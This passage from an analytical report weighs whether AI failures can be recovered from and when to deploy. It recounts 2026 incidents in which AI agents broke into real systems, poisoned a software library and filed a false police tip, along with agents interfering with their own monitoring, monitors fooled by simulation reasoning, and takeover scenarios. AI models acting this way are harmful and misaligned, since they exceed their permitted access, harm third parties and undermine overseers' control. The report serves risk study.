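Developers took much longer to find the failures of 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get private data from one government institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. Agency staff read the email the next day and confirmed the security hole on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

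OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted data or kept its access. The agent had read parts of internal program files, which nobody can undo, though the agency could close the security hole. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

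OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because a more serious incident had led it to search its records. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, said the models included an unreleased prototype. The hacking went on for days. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after others had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

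Anthropic described four break-ins by its Claude models in September 2026. The models were doing hacking exercises built by an outside company and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

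Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a January break-in, which it found in August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of the institute's 43 test runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

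Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases, such as models getting round a restriction to reach data that a website offered only for a fee. The company said these cases had "minimal real-world impact". In the best-known case, Anthropic told a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to think up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model filled in a Philadelphia police form with an invented sighting connected to an unsolved murder. Its instructions forbade it to submit anything destructive but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

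Anthropic found Claude's false tip in its logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The tip had gone to spam and never reached detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so there was nothing to reverse. A more convincing tip could have misled detectives for ten weeks. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring.

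| Failure | Time until someone noticed | What people did | What they could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About two days | Restored the previous model | Decisions made on its advice |
| Deleted database | Less than a day | Restored the data | Apparently nothing important |
| Medicare portal | Nearly eight weeks | Closed the security hole | The agent's reading of internal files |
| Claude break-ins | Up to seven months | Told the victims; changed tests and monitoring | The exposure of private data |
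| False murder tip | Ten weeks | Told the police; cut internet access | Almost nothing |

### Model weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in a day because the model ran on its own servers. A developer gives up that option by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who downloads them can run the model independently. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

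Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they had removed the safety training from one version of Meta's next model, Llama 2, for less than $200. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it acknowledged that it could not revoke access or add protections later. Before the release, it therefore trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk. A developer that can withdraw its model doesn't need such a strict test.

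As with Lumina's engineered bacterium, people can still respond to the consequences of a release, for instance by repairing software that an open model is good at attacking. Open weights can also help with correction, since outside researchers can study the model without a company's permission. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the risk to measure is how much more harm people can do with open models than with closed models or a web search. They found that existing studies hadn't established this for most kinds of misuse.

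Kapoor and Bommasani's test is sensible, but a developer has to apply it before release, using what it knows then. Bengio and colleagues warned that tests can't reliably show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If someone discovers such a capability a year later, the developer of a closed model can retrain it or shut it down, but the published copies of an open model will stay as they are. This is a reason to set a higher pre-deployment bar for open weights, even if the open and closed models look equally safe.

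### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that people will remain able to correct AI failures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the adoption of AI products, which they expect to take decades. Factories, for example, took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, and experiences like that make hospitals careful.

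If adoption is slow, people can find faults while the consequences are still small. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody will put an AI in charge of something important until it has proved reliable at lesser tasks, so people should notice early if it badly misunderstands its instructions. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can test for. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero.

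They therefore want governments to build resilience, for example through incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger computer defences, rather than restrict who may develop AI. They say restrictions would leave AI in the hands of a few companies and create single points of failure, an objection close to Wildavsky's complaint about anticipation.

The incidents of 2026 give this argument mixed support. People outside OpenAI contained the Hugging Face break-in before OpenAI knew about it, which is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want. But the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches and the four break-ins that Anthropic reported all happened during training or testing, so cautious customers could not have prevented them. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against an agent that its developer has connected to the internet. An AI's record on lesser tasks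 is also reassuring only if the AI will behave the same way when more is at stake, and Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo deny that it will.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since explained the limits of their optimism. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and Kokotajlo's group agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems. They also agreed that an AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will arrive so soon. They also disagree with Kokotajlo about whether companies and governments will keep AI away from critical systems.

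### Catching misalignment instead of preventing it

In his 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman offers a plan for the period when AIs are about as capable as human experts. He accepts that developers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time to be sure of getting it right, so he proposes that they concentrate on catching and fixing misaligned models, much as bumpers keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

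Under this plan, developers train a model and then audit it with half a dozen or so largely independent methods, such as trying to provoke bad behaviour or examining the model's internal workings. If they see a warning sign, they look for its cause, rewind part of the training, change something and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. The plan applies Wildavsky's trial and error to alignment and depends on some known technique detecting the misalignment before it does irreversible harm.

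The methods' combined reliability depends heavily on how independent they are. Suppose each of six methods misses one misaligned model in five. If they fail independently, all six will miss only about one in 16,000. But if one misaligned model in twenty has a trait that makes every method miss it, at least one in twenty will get through. Anthropic found a small example when it checked whether its monitors would have caught the 2026 break-ins. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning also persuaded a monitor designed to look for reckless behaviour, though other safeguards would have stopped the model.

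Bowman warns that repeated retraining can also end up selecting a model that evades the audits. How serious this is depends partly on how often training produces an aligned model in the first place. Suppose the audits pass every aligned model and 1 per cent of misaligned ones. If a share $a$ of training attempts produce an aligned model, the share of passing models that are misaligned is

$$\frac{0.01(1-a)}{a+0.01(1-a)}$$

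When half of all attempts to align a model succeed, about 1 per cent of the models that pass the audits are misaligned, but that share rises to about half when only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, even if the audits are just as good.

Bowman wrote in 2025 that he knew of essentially no cases of naturally occurring misalignment that thorough pre-release testing would clearly have missed. A year later Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. After adding one, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

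This is roughly how Bowman's plan is supposed to work, except that the model had already broken into real systems. Anthropic also couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning behind Mythos 5's behaviour, so it can't be sure what it has fixed. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the real internet.

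Bowman expects his assumptions to start failing once systems are substantially better than humans at reasoning, because such systems may be harder to align and may evade the audits in ways no human tester would think of. Like Christiano, he hopes that earlier AIs will by then be doing much of the safety research. His plan does little to weaken the argument about critical tries, since it is a way to get useful and reasonably trustworthy help before the first one.

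### What every recovery relied on

Supporters of the irreversibility argument can reply that people kept the means of correction in every case. OpenAI still had the old version of GPT-4o and controlled the servers. Lemkin had a copy of his data that the agent hadn't destroyed. OpenAI and Anthropic used intact logs to work out what their agents had done, and Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide the evidence of its break-ins. Successful repairs show that the means of repair were working at the time, as they were for six years on Viking 1. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had interfered with their own monitoring.

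The incidents are still useful evidence about stronger systems, particularly about how long failures can go unnoticed. How quickly a developer notices a failure depends largely on how closely it monitors its systems, while the damage done in the meantime depends much more on what the AI can do. If an agent doubled the number of its copies every week, one copy would become about 250 in eight weeks and about 1,000 in ten. Developers might notice this much sooner than they noticed one false tip, since larger harms attract more attention, but they couldn't count on that if the agent was trying to hide.

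The record is also skewed in both directions. Companies can report only the incidents they find, so the record would omit an agent that successfully covered its tracks. But the break-ins Anthropic reported took place with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, so counting them would exaggerate the danger to ordinary customers. The company says the safeguards in one of its released models would have blocked the three break-ins it studied most closely.

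As far as anyone outside the companies knows, no AI has been able to stop people from correcting it. The record therefore contains no trials of the failure the irreversibility argument concerns, and the rule of three can't put an upper limit on its probability. More recoveries like these would show only that developers were getting better at handling ordinary failures, and perhaps at noticing early signs of worse ones.

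In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a scale for warning signs of loss of control. It runs from 0, for normal operation, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work and people have few ways to contain the harm. None of the incidents described here reached level 5. Tkeshelashvili et al. expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give people time to respond at the lower levels. But the scale depends on observed behaviour, so an AI that hid its aims until it could act on them might not raise the level beforehand.

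## What share of AI risk scenarios are unrecoverable

No unrecoverable AI failure has happened yet, so people can only count the ones researchers have imagined or ask forecasters how likely such failures are. Both methods are crude, and both work better for extinction than for permanent disempowerment.

### Apollo Research's count

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) counted loss-of-control scenarios for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for detailed explanations of how an AI could bring about a particular outcome. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

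They sort these events into three grades. A Deviation does some harm but is easy to contain, and Jason Lemkin's deleted database is one of their examples. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is so severe and permanent that society could never recover.

The threshold between the Deviation and Bounded grades is a cost of $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues based it on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The upper threshold is existential catastrophe. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short account of the same work, describes the grades as approximate.

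The harm from a "Bounded" event can still be irreversible. Stix and colleagues compare containment to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which leaves the fallen ones on the floor. A Bounded event could therefore kill millions of people and still leave humanity able to recover.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $544 trillion | Strict |
| People shut down an automated economy they can no longer direct | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
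| An AI helps terrorists release biological weapons worldwide | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
| A security AI locks administrators out of critical systems | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| AIs that manage electricity cause long blackouts | $2.3 trillion | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
| An AI copies itself and steals from financial systems | $3 billion | Bounded |

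The other two concrete scenarios are a war and a second pandemic, both Bounded. So four of the 12, or a third, are unrecoverable. The share among all 40 could be very different, because 28 of them have no grade. It is lowest if none of those 28 is unrecoverable and highest if they all are:

$$\frac{4}{40}=10\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{4+28}{40}=80\%$$

The 28 probably don't resemble the 12 closely enough to narrow this range. Stix and colleagues point out that extinction is unusually easy to price, so their method may include too many extinction scenarios. They priced it by averaging the world's total wealth with an older estimate by the legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000. They also excluded human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, which removes many of the scenarios in which people survive but can't recover. These two biases push the share in opposite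 directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Even if the 12 were a random sample, four out of 12 would be compatible with a true share from about 10 to 65 per cent.

### Problems with the count

Two of the four sources that Stix and colleagues recorded as extinction scenarios are mainly about disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung wrote about the permanent disempowerment of humanity and added that extinction was its most likely form. Carlsmith described extinction as one route to disempowerment. Both outcomes are unrecoverable, so the total of four still holds.

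The count also depends on where a story ends. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagined a network of automated companies that keeps running after people want to stop it. In their best case, people shut it down and suffer decades of hardship, while in their worst case humanity dies before it can organise a defence. Stix and colleagues counted the first ending as Bounded and the second as Strict. Another of the four extinction scenarios is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's group, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. It has a second ending in which the leading company slows down and people survive. In both stories, the same early events lead to either outcome, depending on how quickly people respond.

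The most serious problem for the irreversibility argument is that Stix and colleagues didn't measure recoverability separately. They wanted to rate each scenario on severity and on persistence, meaning how hard the harm would be to stop, but they had too little information about persistence and used the same cost estimate for both. In the terrorist scenario, the AI copies itself to data centres around the world before the attack. Stix and colleagues estimated the attack's cost by comparing it to COVID-19, and so classified it as Bounded. That estimate doesn't show whether anyone could remove the AI afterwards.

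The share of written scenarios that are unrecoverable doesn't measure how likely an unrecoverable disaster is, because authors choose outcomes that are frightening, easy to explain or useful for planning, and they copy one another. Nobody could work out the risk of flying by counting newspaper articles, since newspapers report far more plane crashes than safe landings. The count does show that researchers who discuss loss of control often have recoverable disasters in mind, so a policymaker who takes "loss of control" to mean the end of humanity will misunderstand much of this literature.

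### Whether an AI could kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied only human extinction, not the collapse of society, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, explained it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are so adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try.

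They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, since some people would probably survive even if it launched every warhead in the world. They couldn't rule out extinction by disease, but a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and they thought the species might eventually recover from a few thousand. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

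The threat that came closest to refuting the hypothesis was the mass production of greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, which could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as calling this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The RAND team added that it was unclear how an AI would be instrumental in producing the gases.

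According to Vermeer, an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep running without human maintenance. The team concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. But Vermeer thought someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

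These requirements make extinction look difficult, but an AI could make recovery impossible without meeting all of them. It could aim only to prevent people from interfering, not to kill everyone, and it could keep people alive to maintain it. RAND's findings are therefore good evidence that killing everyone is harder than many people assume, but weak evidence about whether humanity could recover from a takeover.

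The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, makes a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that conquerors seldom take power by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. Once an AI had control, the Observatory argues, it could take any length of time to cause extinction. The Observatory also criticizes RAND for giving no reason why a highly intelligent AI would limit itself to three already known threats.

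The Dutch example shows that a conqueror can win without killing many people, but not that the conquest will last. Like France, the Netherlands regained its independence because Germany had failed to defeat other countries. An AI would have to control or deter every country that could organise a recovery. The point about unknown methods is fair, because RAND can't show that no other method exists. But it is hard to test, because RAND's critics can't show how likely an unspecified method is to work, and a commenter asked why the reply didn't give a concrete example.

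RAND's team also recognised that an attacker might combine methods, so that no single one would have to kill everybody. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could go extinct even after surviving the initial catastrophe.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Even without an attack, people might lose the ability to correct their mistakes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that the army might refuse an order.

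If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will need people less, and competition will push them to replace people even if they would rather not. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and so have less reason to listen to them. This can happen without any AI planning it, even if each system does exactly what its owner asks.

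Kulveit and colleagues argue that one remedy, having the state tax AI companies and share the money, would move the problem to the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would depend on it for their income, while the government would depend on AI for its revenue. If the government later stopped serving its citizens, they would have less power to object.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and have little influence over its direction. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy. Either could be unrecoverable, though people might take a long time to notice that anything had gone wrong in the relative case.

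The argument for irreversibility is that people would lose the power to correct mistakes once their work was no longer needed. Strikes work because employers need workers. Terrible governments in the past still relied on human labour, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this dependence on people, making their loss of influence "effectively irreversible". Governments eventually overruled the lead industry, but people in a gradually disempowered society might no longer be able to overrule a harmful industry.

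If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the irreversibility argument applies to more than misaligned AI, because competition between companies and countries could prevent correction even if every AI were obedient. But they argue mainly from incentives, with little measurement so far. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, which would show whether human influence is falling and how fast.

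Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route, which she calls "accumulative" risk, in contrast to "decisive" risks such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence. In this scenario, AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and unemployment gradually weaken institutions. A modest shock that a healthier society would have absorbed then sets off failures in one system after another, ending in a collapse from which people can't recover.

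Kasirzadeh gives a better explanation of why a weakened society might collapse than of why the collapse would be permanent. She leaves open how much damage would bring a society to the critical threshold. Survivors of such a collapse might also find it easier to rebuild than survivors of an AI takeover, because there might be no hostile AI trying to stop them.

### Is there a point of no return?

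In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He thinks this could come years before an AI visibly takes over. If their influence fades gradually, though, a single date may be only a convenient approximation.

A simple calculation shows how a slow process could have a point of no return that nobody notices. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and competition takes away 3 points a year. Suppose also that they can win back 5 per cent of whatever influence they still have, because they need influence to get more of it. If $h$ is their present influence, the yearly change is

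$$0.05h-3$$

The yearly change in $h$ is zero when $h$ is 60. People can win back more influence than they lose when $h$ is above 60, but their losses grow every year when it is below. If people have let their influence fall to 55, they will lose only a quarter of a point in the following year, so the change will be hard to see. But unless something else intervenes, they will have no influence left after about 51 years.

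The result reverses if people resist harder as they lose more. Suppose they win back 5 per cent of the influence they have lost, so that the yearly change is

$$0.05(100-h)-3$$

Their influence then settles at 40, however low it falls first. They end up much weaker, but there is no point of no return. The numbers are invented, but the two assumptions are close to the ones people actually disagree about.

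Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people would notice what was happening to them, organise and fight back, as they have with earlier technologies, so events could take a different course or reverse. He also warns that the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious social conflict, so resistance wouldn't necessarily be peaceful or successful.

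Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance and argue that it needs the power that people would be losing. Both sides could be right at different times. Opposition would be most effective early, while employers still need workers and governments still need voters, but the harm might not yet be obvious enough to provoke it. Whether gradual disempowerment would be irreversible therefore depends heavily on how quickly people recognise it.

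### From catastrophe to failed recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate two questions that are easy to run together: how likely a catastrophe is, and whether people could recover from it. Let $C$ be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let $Q$ be the chance that, if it happens, humanity avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. The total chance of an unrecoverable outcome $E$ is

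$$P(E)=P(C)(1-Q)+P(E\text{ without }C)$$

The last term covers outcomes that don't involve a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, an 80 per cent chance of recovering from one, and a 3 per cent chance of losing control permanently without one. The chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe is then 2 per cent and the total chance of an unrecoverable outcome is 5 per cent, so a study of catastrophes alone would miss more than half the risk.

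The formula also shows why a low share of unrecoverable failures isn't necessarily good news. In the same example, the chance of a recoverable catastrophe is 8 per cent and the chance of an unrecoverable one is 2 per cent, so a fifth of catastrophes are unrecoverable. If a new safeguard cut those chances to 2 per cent and 1.5 per cent, everyone would be safer, but about 43 per cent of the remaining catastrophes would be unrecoverable. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore advise comparing total risks.

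A society that hasn't recovered after 100 years may still recover later, so showing that a loss is permanent requires explaining what would keep preventing recovery. Extinction needs no further explanation. A hostile AI that remained in power would be a good explanation for permanent disempowerment, but ruined cities and broken supply chains wouldn't be enough to explain a permanent collapse.

History gives some reason for optimism about recovery from collapse. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-1300s, but governments, trade and universities survived. After the palaces of Bronze Age Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for about four centuries, then regained it by adapting the Phoenician alphabet. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so survivors who lost it might be able to reinvent it.

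In a 2020 analysis of civilisational collapse, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered more extreme disasters, which killed 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of people. She thought it fairly unlikely that any of them would lead directly to extinction. Survivors would have stored food, tools and books, and many would live far from the worst damage. However, avoiding extinction is easier than rebuilding an industrial society. Her analysis is also mostly informed reasoning, because nothing comparable has ever happened.

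The historical cases also lack much of what makes AI worrying. The Greeks could learn from neighbours who still used writing, but a global collapse might leave no such neighbours. People have already used much of the most accessible coal and oil, although survivors could salvage metal from ruins. Most importantly, the plague did not deliberately hinder recovery. The evidence supports a fairly high value of $Q$ for an AI accident that ends when the machines stop, but not for a takeover by an AI that keeps working against people.

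### What forecasters expect

Forecasts can include considerations that a count of stories leaves out, but they rely heavily on personal judgement. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. People in the industry call their best guess at the probability of disaster "p(doom)". Some mean only extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, so comparing their numbers directly is often a mistake.

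Estimates vary widely even for extinction alone. Vermeer writes that forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0 to 10 per cent, and he doubts that such predictions help policymakers much. The review *Extinction of the human species* gathers experts' judgements about many possible causes, including AI, and concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but can't be ruled out.

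The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The participants included specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Both groups thought AI was more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction, and the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters about both.

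Dividing a forecaster's probability of extinction by the same person's probability of catastrophe gives the share of catastrophes that the forecaster expects to end in extinction. Someone who answers 10 per cent for catastrophe and 2 per cent for extinction expects one catastrophe in five to kill almost everyone. (This assumes that extinction would happen quickly enough to count as a catastrophe too.) The calculation doesn't work reliably for a group's medians, as an invented group of three shows:

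| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Share ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Second | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Third | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Median | 10% | 0.9% | 40% |

The median forecast for extinction divided by the median for catastrophe is 9 per cent, but when the share is calculated separately for each forecaster, the median is 40 per cent. Both figures leave out every unrecoverable outcome in which people survive. An AI takeover that killed nobody, for example, would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under the tournament's definitions.

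Carlsmith gave a more direct estimate in an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered cases where misaligned AIs seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. He put the chance that such a failure would grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity at 40 per cent, and the chance that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95 per cent. Together, the estimates imply that about 38 per cent of these trillion-dollar failures would be unrecoverable. He put the overall risk of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at roughly 5 per cent, and later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

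In his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, Paul Christiano estimated a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future within the same period at 46 per cent. On those estimates, most people would survive in more than half of the irreversible outcomes. Christiano warned that he gave different numbers on different days.

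Surveys of larger groups have tended to combine extinction and permanent disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some of the researchers were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5 per cent. The question is close to the right one for the irreversibility argument because it covers both outcomes, but the answers don't show how researchers divided the risk between them.

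When Grace and colleagues asked another group only about cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median answer was 10 per cent. A narrower set of cases can't be more likely than a broader set that includes it, so either the wording of the question affected the answers or the two groups differed by chance. A difference of a few percentage points between surveys may therefore mean very little.

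### Where scenarios and forecasts agree

In both the scenarios and the forecasts, extinction is a minority of serious AI failures. A third of Apollo's concrete scenarios end in it, RAND's team found it hard to bring about, and the tournament's forecasters thought it less likely than a catastrophe that people survive. Still, the unrecoverable share is too large to ignore, at least among researchers who take these risks seriously. The similarity between Apollo's third and Carlsmith's 38 per cent is partly a coincidence, because Stix and colleagues counted scenarios, whereas Carlsmith estimated what would happen after a particular kind of misaligned AI had already done enormous damage. The two figures aren't independent either, because Carlsmith wrote one of Apollo's four extinction scenarios.

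The largest uncertainty concerns permanent disempowerment. Stix and colleagues excluded it, RAND didn't study it, and the tournament's questions about deaths wouldn't cover it. Christiano's estimates suggest that it could be a large part of the unrecoverable total, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible way it could happen. Counting only extinction probably understates how many AI failures people would be unable to correct.

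For a pre-deployment safety bar, the probability of an unrecoverable failure matters more than the share of failures that are unrecoverable. If a system has a 0.3 per cent chance of serious failure and a third of those failures are unrecoverable, the unrecoverable risk is 0.1 per cent. If another system has a 20 per cent chance of serious failure and one in 20 of those failures is unrecoverable, the risk is 1 per cent, ten times as high.

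## Economic models of deploying before the risk is known

Even a good estimate of the chance of an unrecoverable failure doesn't settle when to deploy an AI system, because people may learn more about the risk by waiting. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, starting with decisions about forests and wild land.

### The value of waiting for information

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a government should develop a natural area if nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future. A government that preserves the land can still build on it after learning that few people care about it, but it can't restore the land after building if people turn out to value it highly. Because only preservation lets the government act on what it learns, it is worth more than a comparison of average costs and benefits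 would suggest.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result with the example of a ring road around Paris that might run through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will take irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk itself.

Economists call this extra value "quasi-option value". The OECD explains in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that it depends on a chance to learn as well as on uncertainty and irreversibility. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned the idea into a rule that companies should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delaying it exceeds the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting.

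The result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the result holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new AI system is unsafe. If it is safe, it yields 110 points of benefit when deployed now, or 100 after a year's wait. If it is unsafe, it costs 1,000 points and nobody can stop the harm. The expected value of deploying now, which weights each outcome by its probability, is

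$$0.95\times110-0.05\times1000=54.5$$

If people wait a year and learn the truth, they will deploy the system only if it is safe. Waiting is therefore worth

$$0.95\times100=95$$

Now suppose instead that people could stop the harm from an unsafe system at a total cost of 20 points. Deploying now would be worth

$$0.95\times110-0.05\times20=103.5$$

which beats waiting. The chance that the system is unsafe is still 5 per cent, but the better choice has changed because people can correct the mistake.

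The figure of 95 assumes that a year of testing reveals the truth. Suppose the tests reveal danger only with probability $d$, though they never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then worth

$$95-50(1-d)$$

This exceeds 54.5 only if $d$ is more than 19 per cent. If the tests revealed nothing, waiting would be worth 45, less than deploying at once, even though the harm would be just as irreversible.

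Bernanke's rule gives the same threshold. Waiting a year loses 9.5 points on average, because the system is safe 95 per cent of the time and delaying a safe system loses 10 points of benefit. The information from the tests is worth $50d$ points, so waiting is better when $50d$ is greater than 9.5. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning, given that people wait, from the net value of waiting. With perfect tests, the value of learning in this example is 50 points and the net value of waiting is 40.5.

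Irreversibility therefore justifies delay only if waiting produces information that could change the decision and the decision-maker is willing to act on it. In Kokotajlo's war games, companies went ahead after their own AIs had warned them, so a longer wait would have gained them nothing. A misaligned AI that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would also push $d$ towards zero.

Delay is harder to justify when the risk is smaller. If the chance of danger were 1 per cent instead of 5, a year's wait would be worthwhile only if the tests caught at least 99 per cent of unsafe systems. False alarms also weaken the case for waiting. At a 5 per cent risk, tests that catch half of all unsafe systems are worth a year's wait only if they wrongly reject fewer than about 16 per cent of safe ones.

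### Learning over time

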